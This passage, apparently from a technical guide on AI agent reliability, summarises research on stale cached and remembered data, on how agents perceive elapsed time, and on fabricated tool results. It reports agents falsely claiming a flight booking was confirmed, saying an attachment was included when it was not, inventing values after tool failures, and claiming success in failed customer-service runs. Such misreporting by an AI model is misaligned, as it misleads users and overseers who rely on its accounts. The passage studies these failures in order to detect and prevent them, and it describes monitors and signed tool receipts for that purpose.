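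Many agents also have a long-term memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations. A value in a note may be months old, and the note often has no date to show its age.

### How fast values go out of date

Two simple models help to judge how much a given age matters. The numbers here are illustrations, not measurements of real accounts or shares.

Some values, such as an address or a medication list, stay the same until something changes them. If changes arrive independently at an average rate *r*, the chance that at least one has arrived by age *a* is

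*P* = 1 − exp(−*ra*).

If a value changes once every five days, *r* is 0.2 per day, and the chance that it has changed is 18% after one day and 75% after a week. A total changes whenever any of its parts does, so its rate of change is the sum of theirs. A sum of 20 prices that each change once in 100 days goes out of date as fast as a single value that changes every five days.

The model assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, which is wrong for scheduled announcements. If a company reports every 91 days, the formula gives yesterday's copy of its latest quarterly revenue a 1% chance of being out of date. The real chance is close to zero on most days and close to 100% on the day of the results. Changes also cluster around sudden events. A medication list can stay the same for a year and then change five times during one hospital stay.

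An average rate can also hide large differences between records. Suppose accounts change once every five days on average, but a tenth of them produce 90% of the changes. After one day, an account in that tenth has an 83% chance of having changed, compared with 2% for any other account.

A share price moves almost constantly during trading, so it makes more sense to ask how far it has moved than whether it has. If price moves in separate periods are independent and equally volatile, the typical move grows with the square root of time. Take a share with a daily volatility of 2%, meaning that its daily percentage changes have a standard deviation of 2%. For a 15-minute delay in a 390-minute trading session, the typical move is

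2% × √(15 ÷ 390) ≈ 0.39%.

On a $50,000 order, that is about $196 in either direction. The model fails around news, when an interest-rate decision or a surprise takeover bid can move a price by several percent within seconds. When an exchange halts trading, the last price stays the same while investors' view of the company changes. The model also spreads the day's movement evenly over the session, although trading is usually more volatile near the open and the close.

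### Refresh schedules

Systems that keep copies of data usually refresh them on a schedule to limit their age. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) measured how well this works by simulating a company's records of software licences, prices, staff and contracts, and logging every change in a ledger. An agent then answered 180 questions from copies of the data.

The ledger let the researchers check whether each wrong answer had been right when the system last refreshed the data behind it. If it had, they counted it as a freshness error. If not, they counted it as a reasoning error. The distinction is useful because more frequent refreshing can prevent freshness errors but not reasoning errors, such as adding up the wrong column.

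The system refreshed licence assignments and user status every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. The researchers compared this schedule with a cache they never refreshed.

| | Freshness errors, 1 day after building the cache | Freshness errors, 28 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | 7 | 4 |
| No refresh | 7 | 45 |

At 28 days, overall accuracy was 65.0% with the schedule and 36.7% without it. The researchers conclude that refresh scheduling, not cache age, governs staleness. By "cache age" they mean the time since the cache was first built. With a daily refresh, a value is never much more than a day old, even in a cache that has existed for years. The age of the value still matters, and the schedule works because it keeps that age low.

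Errors also depend on how often the data change. At 28 days, the contract terms were 29 days old with or without the schedule, yet they caused no errors because contracts seldom changed. Prices caused all four errors that remained under the schedule. Singh and colleagues describe exposure as the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change. This agrees with the formula above when *ra* is small, because 1 − exp(−*ra*) is then close to *ra*. Across all the runs with scheduled refreshing, every error caused by prices came from a question about total spending or the highest total, as expected if the parts' rates of change add up.

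The experiment used one model and synthetic data, so it can't show how common freshness errors are in real companies. The difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 4 and 45 is much too large. The system's count of expired copies was misleading. It was zero with the schedule because the system renewed every copy in time, but it was also zero without the schedule because the software never ran the expiry check. The researchers recommend recording when each kind of record was last refreshed.

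### Elapsed time in a conversation

Refreshing a cache does not update a response that is already in the agent's context. The model receives the same text whether the user replies after ten seconds or ten days. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) states that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time", where tokens are the pieces of text it processes.

A developer can add the time to each message, but agents don't necessarily use it well. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios that range from published regulations to stock markets. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool response could answer, and has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool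 again. Of the 5,592 resulting cases, the researchers kept the 3,016 in which people had a clear preference. They scored each model by averaging its rate of agreement with people on the cases that called for a tool and its rate on those that didn't, so a model that guesses scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, which was expected because the three versions of a conversation then look identical. More worryingly, no model scored above 65% even with timestamps. Most models called tools more often when given timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they treated the number of messages as a sign of age. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

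Reminding models to consider the elapsed time had little to no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, but made little difference to most others. Direct preference optimisation, which barely reduced how often models adopted false values in Yang and colleagues' experiments, produced large gains here on scenarios that the models hadn't trained on, probably because a timestamp gives the model something visible to learn from, while a plausible false value may not. The researchers trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

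TicToc measures agreement with people, not whether the data had changed, and people had no clear preference in 46% of the original cases. Its models date from 2025 or earlier.

A test with newer models shows that agents can know the date and still rely on stale data. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave agents a stored booking, such as a health check on May 6, with notes on how to prepare for it. The user returned one or four months after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. Four of the five models show their reasoning, and these four nearly always called a clock tool when the question didn't include the date. But in 116 of 346 answers, the model wrote in its reasoning that the appointment had passed and still advised the user as if it were upcoming.

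Two models produced 111 of those 116 answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 58 of 87 answers, but its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 84, so not every current model makes it. All four models compared dates almost perfectly when asked directly, so the error isn't a problem with arithmetic.

Putting the current date in the question reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. When software compared the dates and stated that the appointment had passed, the error fell from 73 cases to none out of 123. TicToc, however, found that telling models how much time had elapsed brought little improvement. The tasks and models differ, but one plausible explanation is that a model given an elapsed time must still decide whether it is too long, a step it can skip when told that the date has passed. This favours having software compare a value's age with a limit and tell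 the agent when the value has expired.

Such a message shows only that the old information no longer applies. After the researchers told models that the appointment had passed, 54% of the answers contained wording associated with a completed event, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had attended. Some of that wording was hedged, so the share of answers that made unfounded assumptions is probably lower. An agent could make a similar mistake with an expired balance by guessing the new one instead of fetching it.

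### Replacing old responses in the context

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a record changes after an agent has read it. In 40 tasks, the agent read a file that contained an altered fact, and the researchers then restored the original fact, so a second read would have given the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 reached the right answer in only 20 of the 40 tasks, GLM 5.2 in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24. All three solved every task when the file never changed.

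Adding an alert that somebody had modified the file raised these scores to 26, 23 and 31. The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it did not.

The researchers' system, Concord, links each tool response to its source and watches for changes. After a small change, it updates the old text in the context. After a larger one, it removes the text and makes the agent read the source again. With Concord, all three models solved all 40 tasks and used less text than with the alert. The evidence for replacing stale data is therefore stronger than the evidence for warning about it, but it covers only local files whose changes Concord could detect. If a bank or price service doesn't announce changes, the developer has to set an age limit on the data or check repeatedly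 for updates. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a design for agents that edit documents, labels results extracted from a file as "stale" after an edit until the software refreshes them.

### Old facts in long-term memory

Many memory systems retrieve the notes whose meaning is closest to the question. This works badly for facts that change, because an old note about someone's employer matches the question as well as a new one does. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested such a search on 468 real facts that had changed, such as athletes' teams and the holders of public offices. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

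Sorting the closest matches by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases, but the model could still read the older versions. In one set-up, the current fact came first 98.9% of the time, usually with older versions below it. Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, answered only 32.7% of the questions correctly from these notes. Adding the year to each note raised its score to 98.3%, and raised the larger GLM-4.6's from 68.4% to 95.7%. Showing dates is therefore an easy remedy, if the dates are right and the memory system returns them. Mem0, a widely used system, returned no validity dates in the versions Murshed tested.

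A memory can also replace the old note with the new one. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compared the two approaches on tasks where the agent had to act, such as paying a refund whose amount the customer and the company had revised in a later conversation. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents with a search-based memory succeeded in 30% to 95% of the tasks with a revised fact. Agents whose memory overwrites old facts, or rewrites a summary after each conversation, succeeded in 70% to 100%. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5, agents succeeded in 75% of tasks with the search-based memory and 100% with each of the other two.

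The agent sometimes failed to use the latest value even when the search found it. In an earlier run with GPT-4.1 mini, the search returned the latest value in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. The real number may be somewhat higher than 30, because the automatic check missed some cases in which the agent wrote the value in another format.

Mishra and Mishra also measured stale-memory harm, which is the success rate with a clean memory minus the success rate after they added outdated records. With outdated records injected at a rate of 30%, the harm was 25 percentage points for a hybrid memory that combined a fact store with search. This was the only result in that test that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fact store alone lost 20 points, which is suggestive but less certain. The hybrid also did worse than the fact store alone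 on revised facts, because its search brought back values that the store had overwritten. The harm figures come only from customer-support tasks.

Overwriting isn't always suitable, because an auditor may need last month's balance and a doctor may need to know which drugs a patient used to take. Murshed warns against destroying old versions where the history is itself the record. A memory system can mark them as invalid instead, but its search then has to use the marks. Graphiti, another memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search didn't use the marks and ranked a current fact first only 34.7% of the time. When the search used them to rank valid facts first, the rate rose to 83.3%.

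All these methods depend on recognising that a new fact replaces an old one, which is hard when nobody says so. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant shouldn't suggest a bike route that week. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each. The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the answers right.

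The scores depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. When the new message concerned the same fact as the old one, such as the user's home city, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the old fact was out of date in 92% of direct questions. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, the model objected in only 30% of cases. For indirect changes, such as the broken leg, the rates were 69% and 14%. An agent that has received a correction can therefore still accept the stale value if the user's question assumes it.

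Chao and colleagues also built a memory system called CUPMEM, which updates the list of older notes that are still usable each time a new message arrives. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini came from rejecting outdated assumptions. On ordinary requests that depended on the new fact without mentioning it, CUPMEM scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones, while Gemini scored 71% and 55%. Marking old notes as out of date evidently doesn't ensure that an agent takes the new ones into account when it plans.

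### Setting an age limit

An age limit is the greatest age at which an agent may use a value without fetching it again. If the developer accepts a chance *p* that the value has changed, the first formula above gives a limit of *a* = −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *r*. The table uses assumed rates of change, so its values are not recommendations for real systems.

| Value | Assumed time between changes | Limit for a 1% chance of change | Limit for a 5% chance |
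|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of a busy account | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Stock of a spare part | 5 days | 72 minutes | 6 hours |
| Medication list of a stable patient | 30 days | 7 hours | 37 hours |
| Terms of a contract | 1 year | 4 days | 19 days |

A developer can set the maximum age of a share price by choosing the largest typical price move that is acceptable. If daily volatility is 2% and the acceptable move is 0.1%, the maximum age in a 390-minute trading day is 390 × (0.1 ÷ 2)², or about one minute.

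The acceptable chance that a value is out of date depends on what the agent will do with it. A balance that is good enough for a monthly summary may be too old for a payment. The rate of change should come from a log of past changes, with frequently and rarely changing records kept separate where possible. Known events, such as a company's results announcement or a hospital discharge, should override the calculated age limit and make the stored value expire at once.

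Developers should measure the age of data from its as-of time. If a response doesn't include one, they should treat the data's age as unknown, because the retrieval time shows only when the agent made the request. A calculated value is out of date as soon as any of its inputs is, so one old price makes a portfolio total out of date even if the other prices are new.

Relying on the model to enforce time limits on data is risky. *ContractBench* (2026) tested whether agents use a tool response only while it is valid, and whether they follow other conditions on its use, in 33 tasks with a simulated clock. Leading models did not comply reliably, and larger or more heavily trained models were not consistently better. Ordinary software can compare two times without error, so it should check the limit and withhold or replace any expired value.

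### Fetching again before acting

A value can be within its age limit when the agent reads it and past the limit when the agent acts, especially if a person has to approve the action in between. An agent should fetch again just before any payment, order or prescription that depends on a value that could have changed. It should also fetch again after it changes a record itself, because a transfer, for example, makes the balance it read earlier wrong. For a contract term that changes once a year, a new request before every answer would mostly add delay and cost.

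The new request has to bypass the cache, or it may return the same copy. The agent's software should then compare the as-of times. If they are the same, the source has nothing newer. If the value has changed, the agent has to repeat the calculation as well as replace the number, and anyone who approved the action based on the old figure should see the new one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent based on the old text.

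Even then, another payment can leave the account between the agent's last read of the balance and the transfer. The bank's own system can close this gap by checking the balance in the same step in which it moves the money, but the agent can't close it by reading more often.

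## Invented results and tools that are themselves models

Fetching a value again doesn't help if the agent or the tool invented it. Suppose an agent reports a potassium level of 4.1 for a patient whose laboratory result hasn't arrived. The agent may have invented the number after the laboratory system returned nothing. Or it may have copied the number correctly from an AI-written summary of the patient's record, in which case the summarizer invented it. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but the errors need different checks. Comparing the answer with the tool responses reveals a number the agent invented. To catch one the summarizer invented, someone has to compare the summary with the record.

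### Answers after a tool failure

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic to find out what agents do when a tool call goes wrong. It has real files, real databases and a local web server, so the agents meet much the same errors as in ordinary software. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 30 multi-step tasks. The researchers put a fault in one tool call per run and gave every task another way to reach the correct answer.

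They did this in 2,100 runs, and a separate model compared each final answer with the known truth. It labelled the answer correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure (no result claimed). Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. They varied even more by type of fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
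| Partial response | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed response | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All nine fault types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

After a denied permission, the agents rarely found the right answer but usually admitted they hadn't. In runs that ended without a correct answer, the agents fabricated an answer 16% of the time after a denied permission and 63% of the time after a partial response.

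Some faults in the table affect databases and others affect files, and some go away when the agent tries again. To isolate the effect of the response, the researchers ran a second experiment that changed only the response and kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the response contained misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it was valid but empty, and in 16.0% when it was a plain refusal. This is good evidence that the partial data itself causes many of the false answers. The size of the effect depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, while the rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 37% and 33%.

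### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time, without retrying or reporting a problem, and bases its answer on that data. The agent received a partial or malformed response in 609 runs and repeated the call at most once in 554 of them (91%). Of those 554, 27.8% ended in a fabrication.

For example, an agent calculated a revenue total of 32,000 from half of the rows, when the true total was 48,750. Its addition was correct, and its only false claim was that the total covered all rows. The missing rows held 16,750, so the reported total was 34% too low. Even if the agent had known that half of the rows were missing, it couldn't have corrected the total by doubling it, since that would give 64,000. It would have had to get the other rows or report that it couldn't.

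Repeated failure doesn't seem to push agents into fabricating results. The researchers reject the explanation that agents retry a broken call until they run out of steps and then make something up, because agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or never. This comparison overstates the difference, because a partial response never visibly fails, so all the runs with partial responses fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When the tool denied access outright, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, so there is little sign that retrying protects agents either.

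A test in which the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning gives better support for silent ingestion. Fabrication after partial responses rose from 38% to 52%, while the overall share of correct answers hardly changed. Apparently the agents sometimes notice that a response looks incomplete while writing out their reasoning, and they miss this when they skip that step.

### Values that are missing but look present

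In RetryRealistic, an agent could reach a wrong answer by using the wrong file or adding incorrectly, and the judge would still label it a fabrication. Sethi and colleagues removed most of these other causes of wrong answers. Their agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call its only tool, which always returned something unusable, so the right response was always to report the failure. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the agent instead stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding it, such as a policy that didn't exist.

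The rate was zero when the response carried an error status. When the status was "ok", it depended on what stood in the value's place:

| Content of a response marked "ok" | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Missing field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |

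Some of these answers only repeated the placeholder or the unreadable characters, which is less harmful than making up a balance. The researchers conclude that the missing error signal explains almost everything, but agents handled the empty and cut-off responses fairly well, and those had no error signal either. Kaynar and colleagues' empty response also led to only slightly more fabrications than a refusal. A better reading of both studies is that agents go wrong mainly when the response contains something where the answer should be. This also explains why cut-off data was the safest in one study and the most dangerous in the other. Sethi and colleagues cut the text before the requested value, so it was plainly missing, but an agent can still add up half a list of revenues.

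Instructions to be honest have a similar limit. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, fabrication after a denied permission fell from 15% to 6%. After partial responses, it went from 38% to 40%, because agents can't report missing data they haven't noticed.

Sethi and colleagues had more success with a status line, in which the agent had to state before answering whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. They also listed the kinds of response that count as failures. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The line also worked with the standard instructions of three agent frameworks (software kits for building agents), though less completely. With CrewAI's instructions, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. Every response in the test was unusable, so the experiment didn't measure how often the line would lead an agent to reject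 good data. An agent that receives only half of the revenue rows would probably still declare the retrieval a success.

Reporting failures honestly needn't make an agent less useful. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) set the tool's failure in advance for 100 tasks and found fabricated details in 28.3%, 14.3% and 0.8% of responses in three sets of results. The share of useful responses rose across the same three sets, from 74.9% to 89.2% to 98.8%.

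### A monitor for the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second AI system that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each further step and can send the agent advice. In an early version, a language model also judged whether the final answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46). The researchers replaced this judgment with four stages, three of which are ordinary code:

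1. **Grounding.** The code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool responses. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. **Recompute.** For a sum, an average or a count, the code repeats the calculation with the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before grounding can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool response.
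4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked.

A rejected agent can revise its answer once, which limits the damage from a mistaken rejection.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth stage, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, and called it an average of 6.4 times per run. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's advice rather than from the checks.

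The monitor reduced fabrication after partial responses only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth stage there was no reduction. In the revenue example, the truncated read produces no error, so nothing triggers the monitor while the agent works. When the agent answers 32,000, the code adds up the retrieved rows, also gets 32,000 and accepts the answer. The later stages also pass it, because the agent did answer the question. The monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs with partial responses. To catch the error, it would need information from outside the response, such as the number of rows in the file.

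The grounding stage is also lenient, since one real value is enough for an answer to pass even if another is invented. But a stricter rule can withhold correct answers. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that withheld any answer with a number that appeared in no tool response. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o mini's answers for this reason. By a rough measure of correctness, only 24% of those were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. This was partly because the rule counted list numbers and parts of dates as claims.

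### Results without a tool call

An agent can also report a tool's result without having called the tool. Gurram calls this fabricated tool use and looked for it in runs with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Of the 13 agents tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B never did it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5% of runs and Hermes 3 8B in 42.5%. These rates are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged. Most of the models tested are now old.

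The harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, was largely the cause. Gurram's harness didn't make the models stop after requesting a tool call. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model's call never ran, the model wrote the request and a final answer in a single response. The harness accepted the answer without running the request, so the answer contained the result the model predicted. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with the model's own tool-calling format. The simulated tools probably didn't cause the problem. In a pilot with four OpenAI models, the rate of fabricated tool use was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

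A developer can prevent much of this invention by making the model stop after each request, or by rejecting any final answer that follows a request the program hasn't run. Invented results are harder to catch afterwards by reading the answers. A simple text comparison rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct, but only 5.6% passed a check of the calls and values behind them. Human reviewers, who had only a description of each task to judge by, accepted eight invented answers in a sample of 85.

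Newer tests suggest that better harnesses haven't removed every problem with tool use. The best of 19 models in *ToolFailBench* (2026) used its tools properly in 86.3% of cases. The other 14% includes both invented results and other errors, such as skipping a tool or ignoring its result.

### Actions that never happened

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, two government bodies, recorded an agent that reported, without checking, that a flight booking was confirmed. In the test, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the agent had to pay for a flight on a simulated travel site and add it to a calendar. After it clicked "Pay", the browser tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then reported a message saying the payment was complete. The next snapshot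 still showed the payment form.

The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and reported that it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. Because the calendar events really existed, any agent that later reads that calendar will receive a well-formed tool response showing a confirmed flight, with no way of knowing that another agent invented the booking.

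In another of the institutes' tests, an agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't attach a staff handbook to an email, then wrote in the email that the handbook was attached. Some agents also guessed a new employee's email address when they could have looked it up in the database.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used 9,876 published runs of simulated customer service by eight models to estimate how often agents falsely claim success. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed to have completed the task in 616 of these, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecoms. Advani suggests that the telecoms share was lower because the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, but says this needs testing in more settings.

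These figures may include honest mistakes. Advani identified false successes by looking for a failed end state and a phrase such as "has been cancelled" in the agent's last message. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking and truthfully reported the cancellation could therefore be counted. Either way, the customer believes the problem is solved, and only the booking system's record can show that it isn't.

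### Tool receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a general way to check an agent's claims against what its tools returned. The program around the model runs the tool calls, so it can keep a record that the model cannot change.

For each call, the program writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and a hash of the request and of the response. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The receipt also holds the number of results and the main facts in them, such as names, dates and amounts, which the program extracts by fixed rules for each tool. The program signs the receipt with a secret key. The model receives the tool response and the receipt's number but never the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

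The model labels each claim in its answer by its basis: a direct reading of a tool response, an inference or comparison drawn from one, an outside source, a finding that nothing exists, or no evidence. It gives the number of the receipt it relies on, and the program looks up that receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. If a customer asks how many payments left an account this week and the bank's system returns three, an answer of "five" fails because it contradicts the count on the receipt, and "none" fails because only an empty response would support it.

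Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. It detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did less well on inferences presented as facts (82.3%), where it partly depends on the model to label its own claims correctly, and on sources the agent never opened (78.4%). The paper's overall detection rate is 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. The system raised false alarms in 4% of error-free scenarios. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so detection in practice could be lower.

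Basu describes the count of results as protected against changes, but the signature in the specification covers only the receipt's number, the tool's name, the hashes and the time. Developers should also sign the count and the extracted facts, which would be an easy fix.

A receipt can't show that the tool was right. The truncated revenue file would produce a valid receipt with the wrong number of rows, and the total of 32,000 would match it. Basu acknowledges this limit. In the test, 98.7% of the claims rated "fully verified" were true, and most of the rest were false because the tool's data were wrong. That percentage may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on how often the tools are wrong. If the tool is an AI summarizer, the receipt proves only that the summarizer produced the summary.

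### Error rates of medical scribes

The best measurements of model-backed tools come from studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Once the note is in the patient's record, any agent that queries the record receives the note as a tool response.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 doctors at a Californian health system to check AI-drafted notes from their own consultations. Of 356 drafts, 18% omitted something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% included or misattributed something by mistake. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctor judged that an error risked serious harm if left in the note. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient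 had diabetes.

The drafts date from July and August 2024, so newer scribes may do better. The doctors were volunteers and checked the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed some errors. The study also didn't compare the drafts with notes that doctors write themselves, which contain errors too.

Later tests also found errors, but they do not establish a single error rate. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories, and found that 46 of 2,160 details (2%) were wrong. The scribe recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, confused one combination drug with another,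 and entered "nil known" under allergies for a patient allergic to prawns.

Error rates of 2% and 11.5% can't be compared directly, because the first counts single details and the second counts whole notes. If a medication history has 20 details and each has an independent 2.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.979²⁰, or about 35%. Real errors cluster, so the true figure is probably lower, but a low rate per detail doesn't imply that most documents are free of errors. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, cites hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% and notes that definitions also differ, with some studies counting only factual inaccuracies and others including omissions.

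An AI scribe can also pass on someone else's error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, 10 when interpreting the patient and 10 when interpreting the doctor. Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Both repeated fewer of the mistakes in interpreting the doctor (3 and 2) than in interpreting the patient (8 and 10), perhaps because they could use the doctor's own words.

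None of these rates applies to tools that read invoices or summarise search results, because the material and typical errors differ. The video scribe comes closest to document reading, but it worked on medicines in a staged setting. A developer who relies on a document reader or an AI search summary should compare a sample of its output with the originals and count the errors.

### What a summary leaves out

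An original record often contains reasons to doubt a value. The date may be old, two entries may disagree, a list may end in the middle, or the patient may have begun with "I think". A summary tends to reduce all of this to one clean statement. If a patient says, "I take ten milligrams, or maybe twenty, my wife has the box," and the note reads "takes 10 mg daily", the reader won't know that the patient was unsure or that someone could check the box.

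Several errors in Taylor and colleagues' study are of this kind. One draft said to take a drug "for one month", although the doctor had made continuing it conditional. Another listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. Both errors left a complete and believable sentence. Absurd errors are easier to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for "plant care". The clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft cardiology note, a line that a hurried reader could easily accept if the patient had cancer.

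Good presentation makes such errors harder to suspect. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair consisting of a clinician's note and an AI scribe's note on the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher for organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The sample is too small to establish a difference in accuracy, but it gives no reason to assume that a better-organised note is more accurate. *For the record*, a review of the technology, warns that fluent notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

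An agent that reads a summary is in a worse position than the doctors in these studies, who had been in the room and could correct the draft from memory. The agent may have only the text, like the agents that relied on a sub-agent's summaries in Yang and colleagues' test.

A model-backed tool can even hide an explicit error. If a sub-agent's search of the allergy list times out and the sub-agent writes "no known allergies", the main agent receives this invented result as a normal sentence with no error flag, and repeats it. To make such errors detectable, the tool has to return its conclusion together with the passages it used, their dates and speakers, and any errors it encountered.

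## Which financial data need a second source

Checking every number twice would make an agent slow and expensive, so developers must choose which ones to check. In finance, an independent source is most needed for data that determine how much money moves, into which security, and to whom. The table lists six kinds. A corporate action is a step by a company that changes its shares or pays their owners, such as a split or a dividend. A custodian is a bank that holds securities for an investor. The limits in the last column are suggestions based on how each kind of data behaves, not legal thresholds.

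| Data | Typical silent fault | Independent source | Difference that should stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices and exchange rates | A delayed price, pence read as pounds, an inverted rate | The exchange's own price or another dealer's quote | More than the price normally moves between the two readings |
| Positions and balances | A trade or payment that is missing or appears twice | The custodian's or bank's record | Any share or cent that pending transactions don't explain |
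| Corporate actions | A new price with an old share count | The company's or exchange's notice | Any event since the as-of time that the record omits |
| Reported company figures | Wrong period, unit or version | The company's official filing | A different period, or a gap larger than rounding |
| Security identifiers | Another company, share class or exchange | The official register of identifiers | Any mismatch |
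| Payment details | An old or fraudulent account number | The payee, through a contact already on file | Any change |

### How much difference to allow

Two correct prices for the same share rarely match, because the price moves between readings. The volatility formula for stale prices gives the size of a normal move, and the agent should stop if the gap is larger. Some faults produce a gap of a recognisable size. London quotes many shares in pence, so an agent that reads the number as pounds gets a price 100 times too high. An inverted exchange rate is harder to spot. If one euro costs $1.25, then $100,000 buys €80,000, but an agent that multiplies where it should divide gets €125,000.

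Exchange rates can also be checked against one another. At $1.25 per euro and 150 yen per dollar, a euro should cost about 187.5 yen, so a quote of 170 means that at least one of the three rates is wrong. This check can miss outdated rates, because three rates from last Friday would still agree with one another.

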